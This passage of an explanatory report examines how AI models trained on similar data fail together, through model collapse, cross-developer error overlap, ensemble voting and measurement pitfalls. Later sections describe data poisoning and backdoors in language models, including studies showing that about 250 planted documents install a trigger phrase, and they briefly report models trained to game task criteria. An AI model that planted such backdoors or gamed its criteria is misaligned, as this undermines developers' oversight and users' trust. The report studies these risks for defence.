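After training on its share, each model wrote continuations of the original passages in that share. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled all the continuations, divided them equally among the models, and trained each model on its new share. They repeated this cycle for ten rounds, once with OPT-125M and once with GPT-2. The total amount of text was the same for every group.

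The measure of quality was perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text it has not seen. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The test text was human-written and stayed the same throughout.

A single model trained on all the data had the best average perplexity for the first three rounds with OPT-125M and the first two with GPT-2. Its predictions then got worse quickly. The group of 16 models started with the worst predictions but improved over time. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best. When Hodel and West ran OPT-125M for 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising.

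They suggest two reasons. First, a model learns little from text that resembles what it would write itself, while another model's text may contain something it has missed or forgotten. Second, once the text becomes bad enough to harm models trained on it, a model trained on less of it is harmed less.

Further tests support the idea that the models helped one another. Hodel and West trained fresh copies of OPT-125M on the output of either the single model or the group of 16. The results were similar, so the group's text was not simply better training data in general. Using two identical models, each trained on all the text, also did not prevent the decline, so having more models is not enough if they are the same. The amount of text per model did not explain the results by itself.

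The advantage of several models grew with model size. With versions of about 350 million parameters instead of 125 million, the single model declined more steeply, and the best number of models over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16. This held for both kinds of model. Even the larger versions are tiny by current standards, and it is unclear whether the trend continues to the models that companies sell.

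Another variant replaced 10% of the generated text with original Wikipedia text in every round. The single model benefited most because it received the most text, but the replacement hardly changed the best number of models. In practice, human writing accumulates alongside AI output instead of being mostly replaced by it, so real models may decline more slowly than these did.

Hodel and West also tried other ways of making models different. Pairing an OPT model with a GPT-2 worked better than pairing two of either kind, even though all the models began with the same Wikipedia text. Two models trained on different portions of the text also did better from the start than two trained on the same portion, but together they had twice as much text, just as the disjoint setting had more records than the fixed one. In the main experiment, where the total amount of text stayed the same, dividing it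 made predictions worse at first.

Perplexity measures how well models predict text, so a group's average perplexity could improve even if all its models failed on the same inputs. The results are evidence that variety can slow the loss of information from a shared pool of text, which could prevent some joint failures later. Testing this would require asking all the models in a group the same questions and counting those that every model gets wrong.

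### Language models trained on different text

The models in Hodel and West's main experiment differed only in which random part of Wikipedia they were trained on. Researchers have recently compared language models trained on different bodies of text, but mostly by their average scores.

In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained small models in the same way on either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or BabyLM, a collection that includes speech to children, dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles. They used 10 million or 37 million words of each. The table gives the accuracy of one set of models with 58 million parameters, which had also learned from the predictions of larger models trained on the same corpus.

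| Test | Britannica, 10m words | BabyLM, 10m words | Britannica, 37m words | BabyLM, 37m words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 64.7% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 76.3% |
| Keeping track of objects in a story | 37.1% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 17.1% |
| Basic world knowledge | 49.8% | 50.1% | 50.4% | 51.2% |

Vaira and colleagues compared models trained on BabyLM with models trained on Britannica 20 times, across several kinds of model and two random seeds. The BabyLM models were better at grammar in all 20 comparisons. The Britannica models were better at tracking objects in 18, perhaps because Britannica's long articles stay on one subject. The size of that advantage varied a lot with the seed, and some models could hardly do the tracking task, scoring close to the 20% or so expected from guessing. Still, the results fit the idea that different sources can make different tasks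 hard.

These results do not show how often the models failed on the same questions. When trained on 37 million words, the Britannica model got about 34% of the grammar questions wrong and the BabyLM model about 24%. The share that both got wrong could be anywhere from 0% to about 24%. If their errors were independent, it would be about 8%.

The same problem affects comparisons of larger models. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports scores on each task for models of the same size trained on different web corpora. On a set of school science questions, a model with 3.4 billion parameters trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 73.7%, and one trained on DCLM scored 70.2%. The second model could have got that score whether it repeated all of the first model's mistakes or none of them.

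Corpora with different names may also share flaws. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data recipe. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching sentence that went against the stereotype. Changing the recipe altered some kinds of bias, but the overall patterns of bias were similar across models.

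A model trained on a mixture of two corpora, Dolma and DCLM, was more stereotyped on one test than models trained on either corpus alone. With 75% DCLM, the mixture scored 63.5%, compared with 61.0% for Dolma alone and 61.9% for DCLM alone.

Some of the smaller differences between recipes may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten models trained on the same data with different random seeds. On one test, their overall bias scores differed by up to 3.9 percentage points, but their scores for bias about physical appearance differed by up to 19.4 points. With only one model per recipe, a difference in a narrow category like this could easily come from the seed instead of the data.

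The 25 models come from *DataDecide* (2025), a public set of language models trained on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters. The recipes are not 25 independent sources, because some are different ways of filtering or mixing the same corpora, and several of those corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how similar models' safeguard failures are, not their ordinary mistakes. Among sixteen models built from four base models, pairs that shared only their starting parameters, or only the order of their training data, had failures about as similar as those of pairs that shared neither. This comparison tested chance differences in training, so it does not show how training on a different corpus would affect these failures.

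Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains language models on different corpora and counts how often they all get the same ordinary questions wrong. The models from *DataDecide* would be a good place to start. *DataDecide* tested whether experiments on small models can predict which data will be best for larger ones, and it evaluated all its models on the same ten tasks. Researchers could take models of one size and compare three kinds of pair: those with the same data recipe but different seeds, those trained on differently filtered versions of one corpus, and those trained on different corpora. If only the last kind had clearly fewer joint failures, developers would know that refiltering the same web pages is not enough to reduce them.

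### More samples of one source, or a different kind of source

Separate samples of one source seem to offer less protection as datasets grow, since Bommasani and colleagues found a shrinking gap between models trained on shared records and models trained on separate ones. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite earlier work in which an ensemble of neural networks trained on random subsets of one dataset did no better than a single network trained on all of it. Dividing up one large source therefore seems a weak defence, except perhaps when models repeatedly train on one another's output, as in Hodel and West's experiment.

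Data from a different kind of source can help even when the samples are large, because it can change which cases are hard. The evidence for this is promising but less conclusive. The image models with the most different errors often differed in training objective as well as data, and the comparison between Britannica and BabyLM did not count shared mistakes. A new source also has to differ in ways that affect the models' errors. Developers had a wide choice of web text for the models that Yahia and colleagues tested, but those models still had similar biases.

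An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose 5% of the skin lesions that a clinic sees are rare tumours. Its first program misses 90% of these and is wrong about 3% of other lesions. The clinic can add one of two programs. One was trained on a separate sample of the same archive as the first and has the same error rates. The other was trained on a specialist archive and misses only 20% of the rare tumours, but is wrong about 15% of other lesions. The table assumes that the programs' errors are independent within each group (rare tumours and other lesions).

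| Second program's training data | Second program's error rate | Cases both programs get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sample of the same archive | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| Specialist archive | 15.3% | 1.3% |

The specialist program makes about twice as many mistakes, but it reduces joint failures by two thirds because it is good at the cases the first program misses. The clinic benefits only if it runs both programs and has a way to settle disagreements between them, such as a biopsy. A clinic that could afford only one program should not buy the specialist one unless missing a rare tumour is much worse than other mistakes.

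## Do models from different developers fail independently?

In nearly every test, models from different developers made the same mistakes far more often than independent models would have. The tests covered commercial products and hundreds of language models. This matters because few organisations can choose the data that their AI systems learn from, and buying from several developers looks like an easy way to get independent errors instead. It is harder to say how much of the overlap comes from shared training data, because many developers do not disclose what data they used.

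### Commercial systems from 2020 to 2022

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined nine products from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. Three recognised spoken commands, three recognised emotions in photographs of faces, and three classified text as positive or negative.

On one set of spoken digits, the three speech products got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on about 2.7% of recordings, but they did so on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. Joint failures were also more common than independence would predict on the other ten datasets. Across the datasets, both competitors often failed on about half of the cases that the best product got wrong.

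Improving one product did little for the people whom every product failed. When a product improved from one year to the next, on average only 10% of the mistakes it corrected were on cases that both competitors also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected. For example, Amazon's product corrected 303 of its mistakes on a set of Chinese reviews, but for each of those reviews, at least one competitor had already been right.

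Some of the joint failures may have happened because the cases were hard. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for people. They looked at a random sample of faces that all three products had misread, and had no trouble labelling them. The check was informal, and critics question whether anyone can reliably read emotions from a face, but it suggests that a case every product on the market gets wrong may still be easy for people.

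### Hundreds of language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. It used two public leaderboards, which record how different models answer the same multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042.

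For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree 12.7% of the time. The average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. On Helm, where each question has four options, the figures were 33.3% and 60%. Every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

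This measure shows how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Two models could both be wrong on only ten questions and still give the same wrong answer to all ten. The measure is also useless for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, because two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find out which pairs agreed most. The table shows how many percentage points each factor added to a pair's agreement, with the other factors held constant.

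| Factor | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, which includes many of the best-known commercial models, accuracy mattered about six times as much as having the same developer in explaining how similar two models' mistakes were. A buyer who picks the two best models from two different companies may therefore get models whose mistakes are unusually similar. They may still fail together less often than two weak models, because they make fewer mistakes.

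Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and later used the ratings to simulate hiring. They compared the models' ratings with their own for some of the résumés. For an average pair of models from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65, and sharing a developer made no clear difference to the correlation.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They calculated how much more two models agreed than would be expected from their accuracy, using the probability each model gave to every option instead of only its final answer. More capable models again made more similar mistakes. They also found that models grading other models' work favoured models similar to themselves.

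The regression has no variable for training data. Developers of commercial models often keep their data secret, so Kim and colleagues could not test whether pairs with more data in common shared more errors. "Same company" probably reflects some shared data, but also shared engineers, methods and code. "Same architecture" may often mean two models started from the same foundation model. Shared data is therefore a plausible explanation for these results, but the study did not test it.

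An outsider can learn little from developers' names about whether their models fail independently. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on roughly 22% of the questions on Helm, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of these. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

### How much a different developer helps

Newer studies compare models from the same family, usually a series from one developer, with models from different families. The difference is small.

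*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of standard tests, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. Using different models did help compared with asking one model repeatedly, since the correlation between two answers was 0.59 for different models and 0.91 for the same model. But with a correlation of 0.59, the formula for the effective number of models gives 30 answers from 30 different models the value of only about 1.65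 independent ones.

A lower correlation may also do little to reduce joint failure. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how well 15 open-weight models judged whether simple claims were true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". They read each model's judgement from its internal activity, using two kinds of simple classifier. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

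The reason is that joint failure depends on how often each model errs as well as on how correlated the errors are. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 25% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, 13.0% of false claims are accepted by both. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, so that the correlation falls to 0.26, reduces this to 11.1%. But if the replacement accepts 31% of false claims, the lower correlation brings no benefit, because 13.0% are again accepted by both.

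Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often three or more models all fail. In a wider test, 67 models from 21 providers all got the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%) wrong. A standard statistical model that accounted for the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but the result suggests that a buyer who checks only pairs of models may underestimate how often a whole group will fail.

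Multiple-choice tests can also hide joint failures, since at least one model in a large group is likely to guess right. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without options, the share that every model got wrong was 12.7%, higher than when the same questions came with options.

### Forecasts and the people who read them

Forecasting is a useful test because nobody can look up the answer in advance. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes were already known, so some may have been in the models' training data, but excluding the questions where this seemed likely hardly changed the results.

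The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so the three together are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent models. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters.

That comparison probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro measures a forecast's error as the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so on uncertain questions some of the correlation comes from the outcome itself. If two people both forecast a 50% chance of heads for every toss of a fair coin, their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. A fairer comparison would calculate the correlation between individual people's errors on the same 568 questions, which Spiro did not do.

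However, all three models erred in the same direction, overestimating how often events would happen by 7 to 14 percentage points. If people adopted the models' forecasts, this bias could spread to decisions that people make themselves.

Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did move towards the models' forecasts, but mostly because the crowd moved towards what actually happened. Any remaining influence was too small to distinguish from chance. However, the test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so they may be less inclined than most people to copy a chatbot.

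Even before ChatGPT existed, the crowd made errors similar to the models'. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of events by about 25 percentage points. Across five topics, the correlation between the crowd's average bias and the models' was 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, adding more human writing of the same kind would not remove these biases, even if each developer collected its own. But the evidence is thin, because it covers only five topics and the crowd's technology figure comes from only 16 questions.

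### Votes among models from several developers

If several developers' models made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would correct most of them. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tried this with 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. The majority vote got only 84.3% right, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

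The average model was right about 75% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of the 15 models would have been right about 98% of the time. Correlated errors removed most of that gain, but the vote still beat 11 of the 15 models. A law firm that didn't know which model to trust would have done well to use the vote, though the best model alone was more accurate.

Models with similar accuracy answered more alike than models from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also from Anthropic.

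A vote among only three models also rarely beats the best of the three. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. The vote beat the best model in 10% of groups on a test of broad knowledge, 5% on a test of common misconceptions, and 0.6% on questions that required combining facts from several documents. In every group, at least one of the weaker models correctly answered a question that the best model missed. But the two weaker models outvoted the best model when it was right about three to four times as often as they corrected it when it was wrong.

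This standard is demanding because a buyer cannot know in advance which model will do best on a particular set of questions. When Kim chose the best model using half the questions and tested it on the other half, the vote beat it more often, in 16%, 13% and 3% of groups.

Choosing models for their differences rather than their brand brings a modest improvement. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models, including GPT-5.6, from 20 providers. They measured difference with file compression, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. If two models' answers to the same prompt compress much better together than separately, the answers share patterns. Tieman and Markou removed the part of this effect due only to answer length and the characters used, leaving a measure of how similarly the models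 construct their answers.

They calculated this from the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a joke, then looked at the models' mistakes on ten unrelated tests. Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared somewhat fewer wrong answers. The correlation was only −0.22, but was negative on all ten tests after allowing for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning.

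Tieman and Markou then picked the 200 most varied groups of five models from about half a million possible groups. Under majority vote, these gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from other groups of equally accurate models. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 against 71.6. The method needs no answer key, so a buyer could use it even where right answers are expensive to obtain. But most of the mistakes remained. Tieman and Markou suspect that there was little variety to choose from because developers' data, architectures and methods have converged.

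These studies include models from the first half of 2026 and a few slightly newer ones. There seem to be no comparable results yet for models released in the autumn.

### Agreement compared with what?

Whether two models appear to fail independently can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose two models both get the same 200 four-option questions wrong, and give the same wrong answer to 120 of them. That is 60%, the average that Kim and colleagues found on Helm. If each model picked one of the three wrong options at random, we would expect them to agree on about 67 questions, so 120 looks like strong evidence of shared errors.

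But test writers try to make the wrong options tempting. Suppose that on each question, 75% of the models that err choose the same tempting option and the rest split evenly between the other two wrong options. Two of these models choosing independently would then agree 59% of the time (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²), or on about 119 of the 200 questions, which would explain almost all of the agreement.

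Neither baseline is right in every case. Adjusting for how tempting a wrong option is makes sense if the option would fool most careful readers. But if it is tempting because every model learned from the same mistaken web pages, the adjustment hides the correlated failure we are trying to detect.

Kim and colleagues' baseline does not allow for some questions being harder than others. When Jo re-analysed the same two leaderboards and allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.

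Jo's second experiment shows that this adjustment can remove too much. The method estimates a question's difficulty only from how many models get it wrong. When Jo included only OpenAI's models, they seemed to have almost no excess agreement, because the method treated every question they all got wrong as hard. As Jo added other developers' models, which got some of those questions right, the excess agreement among OpenAI's models became visible. If every model in a study had the same blind spot, the method could not distinguish it from difficulty.

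On the Helm leaderboard, Jo could not tell whether the models were independent or so similar that the method could not work. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of contributors, the models formed two groups that accuracy and subject matter did not explain. The groups matched who had made the models and how, which is good evidence that the models share at least some errors.

A similar dispute concerns open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) gave more than 70 models 100 prompts that have no single right answer. It measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated text scores near 0 and identical text scores 1. Different models' answers to the same prompt averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to different prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

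Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be more similar than answers to different prompts. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief, typically had similarity scores between 0.70 and 0.72. Similarity between different models therefore starts at about the level expected for answers with different ideas.

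Some excess similarity remained under this stricter comparison. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas. But the 61% comes from answers that a single model gave to the same prompt, so it is stronger evidence that individual models repeat themselves than that different models give similar answers. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the figure for different prompts as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

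Neither team compared the models with people, who have also described time as a river for thousands of years. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of them. Using the same metaphor is not a mistake in any case, so this evidence has little bearing on correlated failure.

Some measures of diversity also give higher scores to less accurate models. Donghwan Kim examined one that counts how often two models are not both right. Two models that are each 60% accurate and fail on exactly the same questions score 40% on this measure. Two models that are each 90% accurate and never fail together score only 20%, so the measure ranks the first pair as more diverse. Across the groups of models in Kim's study, the correlation between this measure and average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99. A buyer who used it to choose a varied group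 would mostly be choosing inaccurate models.

### Why the errors overlap

Different training data can only fix errors that come from the data, and some shared errors come from faults in the tests. The Colombian law test had five questions that no model answered correctly, but none of them is good evidence of a gap in the models' knowledge of the law. According to Manrique and colleagues, one required a document that the models did not have, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a point that legal scholars dispute. The right answer to the other two was an option such as "none of the above", which models tend to avoid.

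Mistakes in the answer key can also make accurate models appear to share errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 four-option questions. Two models each miss the true answer to 5% of questions, independently, and choose at random among the other options when they do. On most of the 20 questions with a faulty key, both models give the true answer, and the test counts this as the same mistake. As a result, they give the same answer on about 87% of the questions where both are marked wrong. Under the same assumptions, two models that each miss the true answer to 40% of questions would do so on only about 35%.

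Faulty answer keys could therefore make more accurate models seem to share more errors, even if their real errors were independent. This could explain part of what Kim and colleagues found, though they did not test it. Faulty keys should matter less for weak models, which make many mistakes of their own. The study of small models and numerical estimates is consistent with this. An audit flagged possible key errors in 5.5% of its questions, and removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

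The format of a test can create misleading patterns too. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which might point to missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. It depended mostly on one small model, though, so it probably explains little of the agreement among hundreds of models.

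Developers also use similar methods after initial training, such as rewarding a model for answers that people rate highly. Spiro suggests that this could push different companies' models towards the same habits. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which one model's answers became less varied after this kind of training. But none of these studies compares the same models before and after such training to see whether they share more errors.

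Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output, could pass on specific mistakes. It could explain the near-identical errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, but so could an undisclosed common base model. Jiang and colleagues mention AI-generated training data as a possible reason for similar answers, but say the exact causes are unclear because developers keep their training details secret.

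The evidence that shared human-written data causes shared errors is strongest where models have the same unusual misconception. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems, many of them obscure. All four models got 172 questions wrong, and they did unexpectedly badly on very similar kinds of question. They were much more likely to credit a script with a feature it lacked than to miss one it had. Fukui attributes this to the text that all four learned from, which contains far more about some scripts than others.

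That is plausible, but Fukui did not examine the models' training data. Of the 172 shared mistakes, 44% were on one kind of question, whether people use a script for religion. People have written religious texts in many scripts, so the models' answers and Fukui's database may sometimes have been based on different definitions of religious use. The models still shared errors when Fukui left those questions out.

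The small benefit of changing developer also does not show whether shared training data causes correlated failures. We would expect models from different companies to fail together almost as often as models from the same one if every developer trained on much the same web pages, but also if most of the shared errors came from hard or badly written questions.

A better test would use models whose developers have published their training data. Researchers could write clear questions about facts that appear in one model's data but not in the other's, and about facts missing from both. If shared gaps in the data cause joint failures, the two models should fail together mainly on facts missing from both datasets. If they fail together just as often when one model's data includes the fact, something else must be causing the joint failures, and buying a model trained on different data would do little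 to prevent them.

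## Errors and tampering in widely used data sources

Even when developers keep their training data secret, outsiders can sometimes trace a distinctive error from its source into several models. The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", for example, has turned up in scientific papers and AI answers. It may come from a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls, according to Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term*. Software seems to have read straight across two columns of text. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call such mistakes "digital fossils" because they are almost impossible to remove once AI systems have learned them. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* reports that the phrase appeared in models from more than one developer, and that such errors can reach models through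 the Common Crawl web archive.

A nonsense phrase does little harm, but slanted news and deliberately planted text can reach models the same way. A developer that copies the archive may copy that material too.

### Slanted pages in a common archive

Common Crawl leaves most of the data cleaning to its users. For example, it keeps hate speech because some researchers want to study it, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*.

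The mix of pages in a web archive can become more slanted without anyone tampering with it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, examined state media in FineWeb, a filtered collection drawn from Common Crawl. Among the English state media pages, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, or from 33% to 82% under an older classification of the outlets. The last jump began in late 2024, probably because many independent outlets started to block web crawlers. Every developer that relies on Common Crawl loses the same independent reporting at the same time.

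State media still made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but they matter much more in languages with little other text online. In a companion collection for other languages, they supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and over half of those came from controlled outlets.

Slanted text can also spread far beyond the site that first published it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the text in the dataset.

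Waight and colleagues gave a version of Llama 2 extra training on state-scripted news. After 6,400 examples, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect.

Messing, who co-wrote the study, later tested newer models. All of them gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. We would expect this if several developers' models had learned from the same slanted text, though Chinese-language writing in general may also be more favourable to China.

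### A few hundred planted documents

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how a model behaves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could have tampered with ten widely used image datasets. Each dataset was a list of web addresses from which users downloaded the images themselves, so anyone who took over an address could change what later users received. For $60, someone could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets that each listed hundreds of millions.

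Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of this tampering in two of the datasets and found none. But they also found that people used the largest datasets mainly to build smaller ones. Two developers could therefore choose datasets with different names and still train on the same altered images.

Researchers used to describe the strength of a data-poisoning attack by the percentage of the training data it had to alter, which suggested that larger datasets would be safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the larger models generally trained on more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hidden response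 like this is called a backdoor.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had needed the same percentage at every size, the largest model would have required more than 5,000 documents.

Souly and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned existing models. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well a given number of planted examples worked. However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might take more documents. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally add. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text alone slowly weakened a backdoor.

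### When clean data strengthens the effect

Adding clean data can make some planted data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't.

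Their explanation is that the first 5,000 examples always combine the task (continuing a list) with the trigger (the name). The model cannot tell which of the two goes with German, and training favours the task because it is the more prominent feature. The ordinary lists show that the task alone does not go with German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for how much of the trait the model shows when it sees the trigger:

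L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated examples leaves it at 3%.

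The experiments broadly fit this pattern. Replacing all the ordinary lists with general instructions and answers reduced the rate of German answers to zero. A more worrying test used examples of a model gaming the criteria for its tasks, under a prompt that asked it to. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt. The rate was 15.7% when only a fifth of the examples were of this kind and the rest were good answers to similar tasks.

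The researchers fine-tuned small existing models on poisoned data they had built themselves, and did not test the effect in models trained from scratch. They also cite earlier work in which clean data weakened the effect of poisoned data, so dilution sometimes helps, but developers cannot assume that it will.

### More sources for one model, or different sources for each

Suppose each available source has a 2% chance of containing enough planted text to affect any model that trains on it, no matter how much clean text the developer adds. The table shows what happens to three models if the sources are independent of one another.

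| Training data | At least one model affected | All three affected |
|---|---|---|
| One source, shared by all three | 2% | 2% |
| One separate source for each model | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Ten sources, shared by all three | 18% | 18% |
| Ten separate sources for each model | 45% | 0.6% |

Training each model on ten sources instead of one makes it about nine times as likely to be affected by errors or tampering, because a problem in any of the ten can affect it. The extra sources may still be worth including for the gaps they fill, but they don't protect against these problems. Using different sources for different models doesn't reduce the average number of models affected, but it makes it much less likely that all three are affected together.

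The benefit of diversifying training data depends on the sources being independent. If someone posts the same text on hundreds of websites, it can enter many collections that developers gathered separately.

### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to do something like this is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Its apparent aim is to influence AI systems more than human readers. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

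Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

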